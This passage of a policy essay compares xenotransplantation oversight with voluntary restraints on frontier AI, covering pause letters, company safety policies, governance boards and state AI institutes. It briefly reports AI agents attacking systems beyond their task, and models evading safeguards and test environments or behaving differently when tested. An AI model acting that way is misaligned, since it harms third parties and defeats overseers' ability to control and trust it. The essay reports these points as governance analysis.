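EXPAND enrolls people who cannot receive a human kidney, and people on the waiting list who are more likely to die or go without a transplant within five years than to get one (ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Study to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy of the 10 GE Xenokidney*). RESTORE enrolls patients aged 50 to 70 on the waiting list.

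The companies deal with PERVs differently. eGenesis has inactivated the viruses in its pigs' DNA. United Therapeutics' ten gene edits are meant to prevent rejection and limit the organ's growth, so the company has to rely on choosing and testing its animals.

### Who watches for infection now

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a trial can start and what the company must monitor. It has been cautious with the heart trial. United Therapeutics must follow the first patient for at least 12 weeks and send the FDA the results before a second patient can receive a transplant, and the FDA will review both cases before the trial can expand (United Therapeutics, 2026). An independent data monitoring committee checks the patients' safety, and the company will screen patients for animal infections for the rest of their lives.

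International guidance comes mainly from the field's own professional body, the International Xenotransplantation Association. *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation* (Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) is the latest version. Jay Fishman, who signed the 1998 call for a moratorium, led its working group on infection. The group reports that nobody has documented a PERV infection in humans, either in transplant patients or in people who work with pigs. It wants laboratories to keep testing for PERVs, and warns that pig cells in a patient's blood can cause a false positive.

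Porcine cytomegalovirus, a different virus, can damage a transplanted organ and make the patient ill, although it does not infect human cells. It probably shortened the survival of at least one pig heart in a human patient. Keeping the virus out of donor herds is now essential under the guidance.

Much of what was proposed around 2000 survives in some form. Patients still accept lifelong monitoring, and hospitals are to store blood samples so investigators can trace an outbreak. SACX's draft on consent covered the setting and pace of the discussions as well as the form patients sign. The 2026 guidance similarly recommends consent in several stages, with independent educators where possible. The rules for families are much less strict than those in UKXIRA's draft. Close contacts should receive information about the risks, and doctors might test them only if they have symptoms or the patient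 is infected. Hawthorne and his co-authors reject making a patient's place in a trial depend on a relative's consent, unless the law requires it.

The registry that Walters wanted in 1998 is still incomplete. The association keeps an inventory of transplants around the world and is asking the WHO to help turn it into a full registry. In 2004 the WHO's member states urged countries to allow xenotransplantation only under effective national control and surveillance.

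### Britain starts again

On 16 December 2025, nineteen years after UKXIRA closed, a group advising the British government published a plan for introducing pig organs. The ISOU Xenotransplantation Sub-group (2025) found that existing law did not cover whole animal organs, which left it unclear who should regulate them. Beyleveld and his co-authors had suspected this gap when the minister declared UKXIRA's work complete.

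The sub-group recommended restoring and updating the 2006 guidance, with the MHRA as lead regulator. The guidance still refers to the Health Protection Agency and the Gene Therapy Advisory Committee, which no longer exist. That committee had inherited some of UKXIRA's role, and its work passed to a London research ethics committee in 2012, according to Research Professional News' *Gene therapy ethics committee to close* (2012). Britain also needs laboratories that can test patients for pig infections, since some of the tests have not been validated for use in people. Finally, the sub-group asked for a new national advisory committee because no existing body could coordinate this work.

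It did consult the public first. In a 2024 survey of 3,193 adults, 65% thought xenotransplantation should definitely or probably be allowed, and support rose after respondents read basic information about it. Approval by an independent body like the MHRA was the factor most likely to make them consider a pig organ for themselves. The survey is useful evidence of public opinion, but a questionnaire involves much less than the public deliberation Bach had in mind.

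### Did closing the committees matter?

In *The regulation of xenotransplantation in the United Kingdom after UKXIRA*, Williamson, Fox and McLean (2007) argued that a technology with new kinds of risk needed specialist expertise and national oversight. They thought Britain had "quietly disbanded" both and left the job largely to research ethics committees.

The American record partly supports the opposite view. The FDA stopped pig transplants within months of the PERV finding in 1997, which SACX could never have done. The FDA is now letting the heart trial proceed one patient at a time. No pig virus is known to have spread from a patient to anyone else. This is good evidence against a large and immediate danger, but weak evidence about a rare infection that takes years to appear, because few people have received these organs and many had them only briefly.

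The case that SACX would have prevented the cytomegalovirus problem is weak. Its infection experts might have asked harder questions about how the pigs were tested, or they might have missed the problem too. A committee with no cases for fifteen years would probably have lost its experts anyway, as the Cambridge biohazards committee lost its members within three years.

When the first operations on living patients went ahead in the United States, the country no longer had a national committee to debate in public whether the risk to everyone else was acceptable. The regulator that permitted the operations has to keep companies' information confidential. The professional association has partly replaced the lost expertise, but it can't represent the public, and two of the four people in its infection group work for companies that develop pigs for transplantation.

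It was reasonable to close the committees when there was nothing to review, but it was a mistake not to name an event that would bring them back, such as the first application to transplant an animal organ into a living patient. Britain may still get its committee in time, since nobody has yet performed a xenotransplant there. However, the sub-group wants the committee to be time-limited, even though the patients will need monitoring for life.

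## Voluntary restraints and review bodies in AI

Britain and the United States closed their xenotransplantation committees when there was almost nothing to review. In AI, by contrast, companies have trained and released increasingly capable models while researchers, governments and the companies themselves were still working out how to restrain them. Most of the restraints tried since 2017 have been voluntary, and the people bound by them could often rewrite them.

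### Three statements by researchers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organised the three best-known statements. Elon Musk provided much of its early money, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave its largest gift.

| Statement | Who signed | What they asked for | What laboratories did next |
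|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017 | Several thousand people, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI | Cooperation to avoid cutting corners on safety; strict controls on AI that improves or copies itself | Nobody had asked them to stop anything |
| "Pause Giant AI Experiments", March 2023 | Eventually more than 30,000 people, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Musk | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model | Google said in May that it was training Gemini; Anthropic released Claude 2 in July |
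| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | More than 100,000 people within months, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support | OpenAI announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028; Microsoft formed a superintelligence team |

FLI held the 2017 meeting at the conference centre where biologists had met in 1975, and kept only the principles that at least 90% of participants supported. NIH had turned the biologists' statement into rules, but no funder or regulator did the same with the AI principles, so a laboratory could endorse all 23 without changing its plans.

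The 2023 letter was more specific: its signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the key companies, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He also criticised the letter, and there is no sign that it changed OpenAI's schedule. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter's date.

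The scientists who called for a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 were doing that kind of research themselves. But most of the people training the largest AI models had not signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and each company had reason to fear that the others would continue if it stopped.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He says the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the signatories planned to use the time to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. Amodei may be right that research on those models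 would have taught little about later ones, but that is a weaker argument against writing the protocols, and Anthropic published a safety protocol of its own in September 2023.

Like the 2015 summit statement on heritable genome editing, the 2025 statement does not specify who would decide that its conditions had been met. No head of a leading AI company signed it.

### The companies ask for a slower pace

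The warnings of 2026 came from inside the AI companies. In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with decreasing human help. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the report as a call for laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause, and notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public days before. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes a more limited request, that companies prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their successors. This narrower description fits better with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written since. The timing of the filing proves little about motive,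 since such a warning could frighten investors as easily as impress them.

In July employees of the leading companies published an open letter of their own. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, report that the total later passed 1,300 and that the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages of support.

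Berg's group had deferred their own experiments. The AI employees asked the government to develop the means for a slowdown but did not promise to stop any work in the meantime, which made it much easier for their employers to agree.

Amodei went further in September and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of other large AI companies backed the idea.

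Anthropic committed to only one part of the plan without waiting for others. It would give a team of outside evaluators employee-level access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank regulator can impose penalties, while the evaluators, as he describes them, can only report. They are still an improvement on the usual arrangement, in which a company decides what outsiders see. They had started work by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

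In that second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, a judgment the company would make itself.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. He and Amodei disagree largely about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown could not be enough.

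Anthropic's share prospectus might also make a reader doubt how far the company will restrain itself if its rivals do not. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the company will pace itself only if the whole industry does, and that its business plan depends on recursive self-improvement. Some of this is routine, because a prospectus has to warn investors about anything that could hurt the business. But the same executives who tell the public that self-improvement must be pursued very carefully are telling investors that the company could lose to its rivals without it.

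### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight outside members were to meet four times that year to advise the company on subjects such as facial recognition, but they could not stop a product.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. Google had said it wanted a range of perspectives, but the petitioners thought it was seeking favour with people in power. Another member resigned. On 4 April Google closed the council, saying it could not work as planned in the current environment.

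Google dissolved the council before it ever met. The dispute was over who belonged on it, and Google had no procedure for settling that. Google could create or end the council with no more effort than a blog post.

### OpenAI's board and its safety bodies

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. The team did research and had no authority over releases.

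OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other groups, and no regulator took over the team's task. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that OpenAI never delivered the 20% of computing power it had promised. The company said that spreading the researchers across its teams would help it meet its safety goals. That is a reasonable way to organise the work, but it made it impossible for outsiders to check how much OpenAI was still spending on that work.

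OpenAI's non-profit board formally controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that the directors fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. The directors had failed to explain themselves to the staff, and whether or not they were right about Altman, they could not enforce the decision against opposition from employees and investors.

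In May 2024 OpenAI's new board created a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. He left it that September, when OpenAI made it an oversight committee with the power to delay a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the new committee.

The committee gained a firmer basis in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that the law lets weigh a public purpose against profit. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because they oversee charities in their states, and it accepted conditions in return:

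- The committee stays with the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, and covers the company's safety and security work.
- It can require safeguards and even halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
- Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

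These are the strongest formal powers of any AI company's safety committee, and public officials have a written record they can use to hold OpenAI to account. But the Foundation received about 26% of the company in the restructuring, so it too would lose money if the committee blocked a valuable product.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the committee has ever used its powers. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI publishes no record of the committee's meetings or cases, so outsiders also cannot tell whether it is dormant. GAO could at least count the cases reviewed under P3CO, even though those reviews were secretive.

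### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start, and in 2023 it added a trust to choose some of its directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect a growing number of directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

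Critics suspected early on that the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had less power than they appeared to have. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the terms. The company had disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but not how large it had to be. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the trust agreement was still not public in October 2026.

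The trustees have used their main power, appointing directors. Anthropic announced that they had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board. By October 2026 the trustees were entitled to choose four of the seven directors, a majority, but one of their four seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter in force that month, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken a tie.

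Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and rearranged these powers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes the new structure:

| Who votes | What they control |
|---|---|
| The Trust (Class T) | Election and removal of a majority of the directors; generally no vote on other matters |
| The seven co-founders (a single Class F share) | 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally, including the other directors |
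| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | A vote on a few limited matters |
| Public investors (Class A) | One vote a share, always outvoted if the founders agree among themselves |

One of the limited matters on which employees vote could decide whether the Trust keeps its board majority. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, one of the Trust's four seats is "designated". If the trustees nominate someone for it, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to an employee vote. The founders elect three directors and the Trust four, so the Trust's majority depends on the designated seat. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, adds that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee.

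This is probably what Mowshowitz means when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The power covers only one seat and requires the employees' support. It has some merit, because OpenAI's directors failed in 2023 when they acted without the staff, and a vote would at least settle such a dispute under a known rule. But most employees own shares or hope to, and the trustees are supposed to have no such financial interest.

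Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, calls the Trust opaque and says it can stop some company decisions. Class T shares carry no general vote, so most of the Trust's influence has to come through the directors it picks. In October its members were the global health specialist Neil Shah, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and the fifth place was vacant. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the expertise trustees should have, but none of the four is known mainly for work on it. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body, which seems fair.

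The founders' power will fade as they leave, and their special share will disappear once most have gone. Public investors will then elect the remaining directors, while the Trust keeps its majority. The Trust could matter more in ten years than it does now, provided the agreement, which no outsider has seen, still allows it.

The Trust is neither dormant nor dissolved. Nor is there good evidence of capture, since hardly any of the trustees' decisions are public.

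### What the companies promised to halt

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to stop under certain conditions. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for models with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic left the definitions of ASL-4 and above for later.

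Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities during training, each time the effective computing power used to train it had grown fourfold. If the tests suggested that the model had reached ASL-3, the company had to have precautions against both theft of the model and misuse by customers. If these were not ready, it would pause training or delay the release until they were.

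Borrowing from biology was sensible because it tied precautions to the hazard and let harmless work continue, but it left out an outside authority like NIH. Anthropic wrote the levels, ran the tests, judged the results and could amend the policy with its board's approval after consulting the Trust. Biologists also know a good deal about the organisms they assign to each level, whereas testers can easily miss what a new model can do.

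In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 precautions for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. It had the precautions ready, so it did not need to pause. The policy improved the company's safeguards, but eight days before applying them, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

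In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the automatic pause. According to *The pause Anthropic deleted*, an unsigned and hostile web article, the company would now pause only if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the race and that the danger had become "material". A "roadmap" of safety goals replaced the firm commitments. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while reckless ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

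OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are comparable policies. All three companies have made some allowance for competitors.

| Policy | When work should stop | Allowance for competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Training or release, if precautions for the model's level are not ready | Only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe |
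| Anthropic, October 2024 | Much the same, with named capability thresholds | May lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | If leaders judge that Anthropic is ahead and the danger material | Built in: no promise to pause if a rival is ahead |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release of a "High" capability model without adequate safeguards; development of a "Critical" one until suitable standards exist | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after saying so publicly |
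| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Release of a model at a "critical capability level" until an internal body accepts the safety case | May follow the framework only if others in the field adopt similar measures |

OpenAI attached the most conditions to its exception. It must confirm that the risks have changed, judge that loosening its requirements will not meaningfully add to them, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's clause is the broadest because it could excuse the company from a measure before any competitor has done anything dangerous.

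The companies have a serious argument about competitors, since holding back a model protects few people if a rival has already released a similar one that can help someone build a weapon. But Anthropic knew about competition in 2023, when it made the stronger promise, and many people trusted the company partly because of that promise. Its exception at first covered a rogue state, then a careless rival, and now covers any rival that is ahead. Such an exception also weakens other companies' promises, because each company's restraint depends on the others', and a single defector could release them all from theirs.

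Anthropic publicly made a promise to itself and later withdrew part of it. Its board approved the change, and the trustees do not appear to have objected publicly. If a regulator or customer had set the same promise as a condition, Anthropic would have needed outside permission to change it. None of the report's five outcomes describes the change well. Ossification does not fit, because the companies revised their rules every year or so. Capture does not fit either, because these policies never belonged to an independent overseer.

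### The British institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute began as a government taskforce in 2023, with £100 million of public money, and became an institute that November. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Critics worried that the new name signalled less interest in social harms, and the ministers' statement largely supported that reading. The institute continued to test the most capable models.

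The AI Security Institute is "a research organisation" inside a government department, according to its page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). No statute created it, so ministers could close it or rename it again without asking Parliament. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and with inspiring similar bodies in ten other countries. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) thinks it also keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress.

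The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its access is under threat. Britain's Voluntary Licensing Authority for embryo research also had no legal power, but clinics cooperated with it partly because they feared a ban. AI companies have less to fear from one medium-sized country because they could release a model elsewhere first.

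In its November 2026 report *Guardrails for growth*, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said the gaps included statutory access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims and a power to stop. Ministers had already proposed a clause that would let them inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passes it, part of the institute's voluntary work could become statutory. For now, the institute is active and respected, but companies can easily refuse its requests.

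### The American institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, as part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test major new models before and after release. It had a small budget, about $10 million that year, and like the British institute it could not block anything.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said standards should no longer hold innovators back. He kept its role in voluntary testing, with an emphasis on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two name changes in 17 months suggest that the body has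 not become rigid, but such frequent change may make it hard to plan.

The center's condition had worsened by then. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a "tiny" division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), another version of the story, reports that the center's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office.

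The reporting line alone does not establish that a political patron has captured the centre, though people who value its independence are right to be concerned. The centre has always been part of the executive branch, and a president may reasonably want to hear directly from its experts. Establishing capture would require evidence that political pressure changed the centre's findings, and outsiders cannot look for that evidence because the centre no longer publishes them. The empty leadership post and the lack of publications are also some signs of dormancy, although the centre still has staff and they are still working.

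Congress could make the centre more secure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. The bill does not appear to have become law. Lewis's figures suggest that a statute would help the centre survive, but the biosecurity board NSABB has a statute and has still lost most of its members.

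The administration has preferred agreements with companies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked officials to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order created no licensing requirement, EM360Tech notes. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore could not see what commitments a company would break by ignoring it.

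On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord draws on ideas that safety researchers had requested, including outside evaluators, but it relies on boards and committees whose limits are already clear from the companies' own histories.

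The government can act forcefully when it wants to. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American research group. The department's testing centre, however, has to ask companies for access.

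## How far the biological cases apply to frontier AI

### The case for Asilomar as a model

People who want an Asilomar for AI are usually thinking of 1974 to 1976, when scientists paused risky work before it hurt anyone and NIH turned the terms they agreed on into rules. The research then flourished. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes later attempts to apply the model to synthetic biology, geoengineering, human gene editing and AI.

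Paul Berg thought Asilomar had worked because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. This made agreement easier, since the participants could settle in a few days which experiments needed a sealed laboratory but would probably not have agreed about engineering human beings. An AI meeting might likewise agree on how to protect a model from theft.

Asilomar is still a popular model for governing AI. In *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*, the computer scientist Jon Crowcroft likens current AI to recombinant DNA and calls it "too dangerous to let loose". In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published the resulting principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. The conference's secretariat adopted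 the principles in its own name, so they don't commit the people who attended.

Many of the original organisers had doubts much earlier. According to Blue and Hogan, participants at a reunion in 2000 agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had become too polarised for consensus, and scientists now had commercial interests that made it harder to trust them to govern themselves. Both problems are at least as serious in AI.

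### Hurlbut's objection

The historian Ben Hurlbut, who had criticised the gene-editing appeals of 2015, made a broader argument in *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025), an essay in *Science* for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. He argued that Asilomar's legacy was its approach to scientific self-regulation, not the particular rules it produced. Self-regulation may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, he wrote, but it has eventually produced "reactive distrust".

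There is good evidence that self-government was part of the plan. Stevens and Newman (2025), in *Asilomar déjà vu?*, quote David Baltimore telling an MIT audience in 1974 that the coming meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses". Blue and Hogan add that such meetings leave the public and regulators reacting to terms that experts have already set.

Distrust is harder to attribute to Asilomar, because public trust in science depends on many other things. The best evidence is the dispute over genetically modified food in the 1990s. Shobita Parthasarathy, a University of Michigan policy scholar, argued at a 2025 session on Asilomar and AI that the 1975 meeting had neglected issues such as the consolidation of agriculture and private control of public resources (Ford School of Public Policy, *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy*, 2025). Good laboratory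 containment won't reassure someone who objects to a few companies controlling the seed supply.

AI companies' safety policies can also be criticized as too narrow. They concentrate on catastrophes such as biological weapons, so a company could follow its policy perfectly while putting many people out of work. But a narrow policy can still be useful, and narrow questions don't have to be left to experts. The residents on the Cambridge review board of 1976 considered little besides laboratory safety, and they demanded more safeguards than NIH had.

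### The 2025 anniversary meeting

The conference "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology" took place from 23 to 26 February 2025. The historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy organised it with Philadelphia's Science History Institute. About 300 people from 25 countries attended, twice as many as in 1975. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) lists government and company representatives, journalists, artists, social scientists, early-career researchers and indigenous organisations among them. They worked on five themes: pathogens and biological weapons, AI and biotechnology, synthetic cells and mirror life, organisms used outside conventional containment, and the future of biotechnology.

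In the three months after the meeting, groups of participants drafted 27 "entreaties" (requests for others to discuss or act on something) rather than one joint conclusion. Each entreaty needed support from only 10% of attendees, or about 30 people, so two that contradicted each other could both be published.

One entreaty renewed the condemnation of biological weapons, a subject the 1975 organisers had excluded. Another, on AI, proposed tiers of access to models and data, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* uses Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, to argue that voluntary precautions are not enough. Its developers left the sequences of viruses that infect people out of the training data. Within a month of publication, a user had put such data back and posted the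 altered model online.

Making Science Public argues that the 1975 scientists made a promise, which NIH could turn into rules, whereas the 2025 participants only asked other people to act and so gave regulators nothing to ratify. This slightly overstates the difference, because a funder could adopt the proposed access tiers even if the participants had promised nothing. But in 1975 NIH also knew that an overwhelming majority of the field's leaders had voted for the terms. Support from 30 people out of 300 gives a regulator very little evidence about whether a field will comply.

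Critics thought the meeting was still too closed. Stevens and Newman complained beforehand that human genetic engineering was again off the agenda, that participants could declare discussions off the record, and that the funders included the drug company Amgen. During the meeting, campaigners and some academics challenged its democratic legitimacy in an open statement (GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025)). The result was far less definite than in 1975, although the organisers had invited a far wider group. The 10% rule explains some of that, but a group with such different concerns might not have agreed under any rule.

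### Five differences between biology and AI

NIH could enforce the Asilomar terms because it paid for most of the research. Investors and customers pay for frontier AI, and they expect a return. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists profit, competition with China and opposition from President Trump as the main obstacles to the slowdown that company leaders endorsed in September. In funding, the closest biological parallels are Biogen in Cambridge and the private fertility clinics, which NIH's rules did not cover.

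In 1975, "a very tiny number of people" could do recombinant DNA research, Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025). Imperiale, a University of Michigan microbiologist who helped lead the AI sessions at the Asilomar anniversary meeting, said cheaper tools have since spread so widely that it is hard to imagine repeating Asilomar.

Frontier AI is more like the biology of 1975 than that of 2025, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. Their senior scientists have also begun to speak up. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the July 2026 employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, as did Dario Amodei. But the companies are in rival countries, and some publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. Anyone with enough computers can then run or alter the model, as happened with Evo 2, so the small group of developers loses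 control of what it has made.

The hazards of frontier AI are harder to measure in advance than those the RAC reviewed. The RAC dealt mostly with one well-known strain of bacteria, which researchers could feed to mice to check for infection. An AI company can test a model only after at least partly training it. Gain-of-function researchers face a similar difficulty.

AI tests are faster than animal experiments, and a company can run thousands before it releases a model. They are better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than that it can't, because a different prompt or better software tools may bring out an ability the testers missed. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang (2026), notes that models have begun to find ways around safeguards and test environments. Reviewers of *E. coli* experiments did not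 have to consider whether the bacteria would behave differently because they were being tested.

Rules for biological research could go years without revision, but in AI a few months can matter. NIH's first revised guidelines took effect two and a half years after the originals, and Britain's 1990 limit on embryo research did not begin to hold scientists back for about 25 years. Anthropic, by contrast, restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, and launched another model of that class for general use in June.

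A rule that applies only above a fixed amount of computing power can also weaken without anyone changing it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer needs only an eighth as much after two years. The rule would then miss models as capable as those it was written to catch.

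Outsiders may be able to detect forbidden work more easily in AI than in biology. Nobody could have noticed a forbidden cloning experiment in 1974 without going into the laboratory. The largest AI training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide.

It is hard to tell what a data centre's chips are doing, since a data centre serving customers can look much like one training a new model. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of its training. Such a system might confirm that a huge training run had stopped, but it would be much less useful for detecting a small team improving an existing model.

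### Proposals for AI

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed a moratorium that a failed safety test would trigger. If a model showed certain dangerous abilities, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once they had adequate precautions. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a law.

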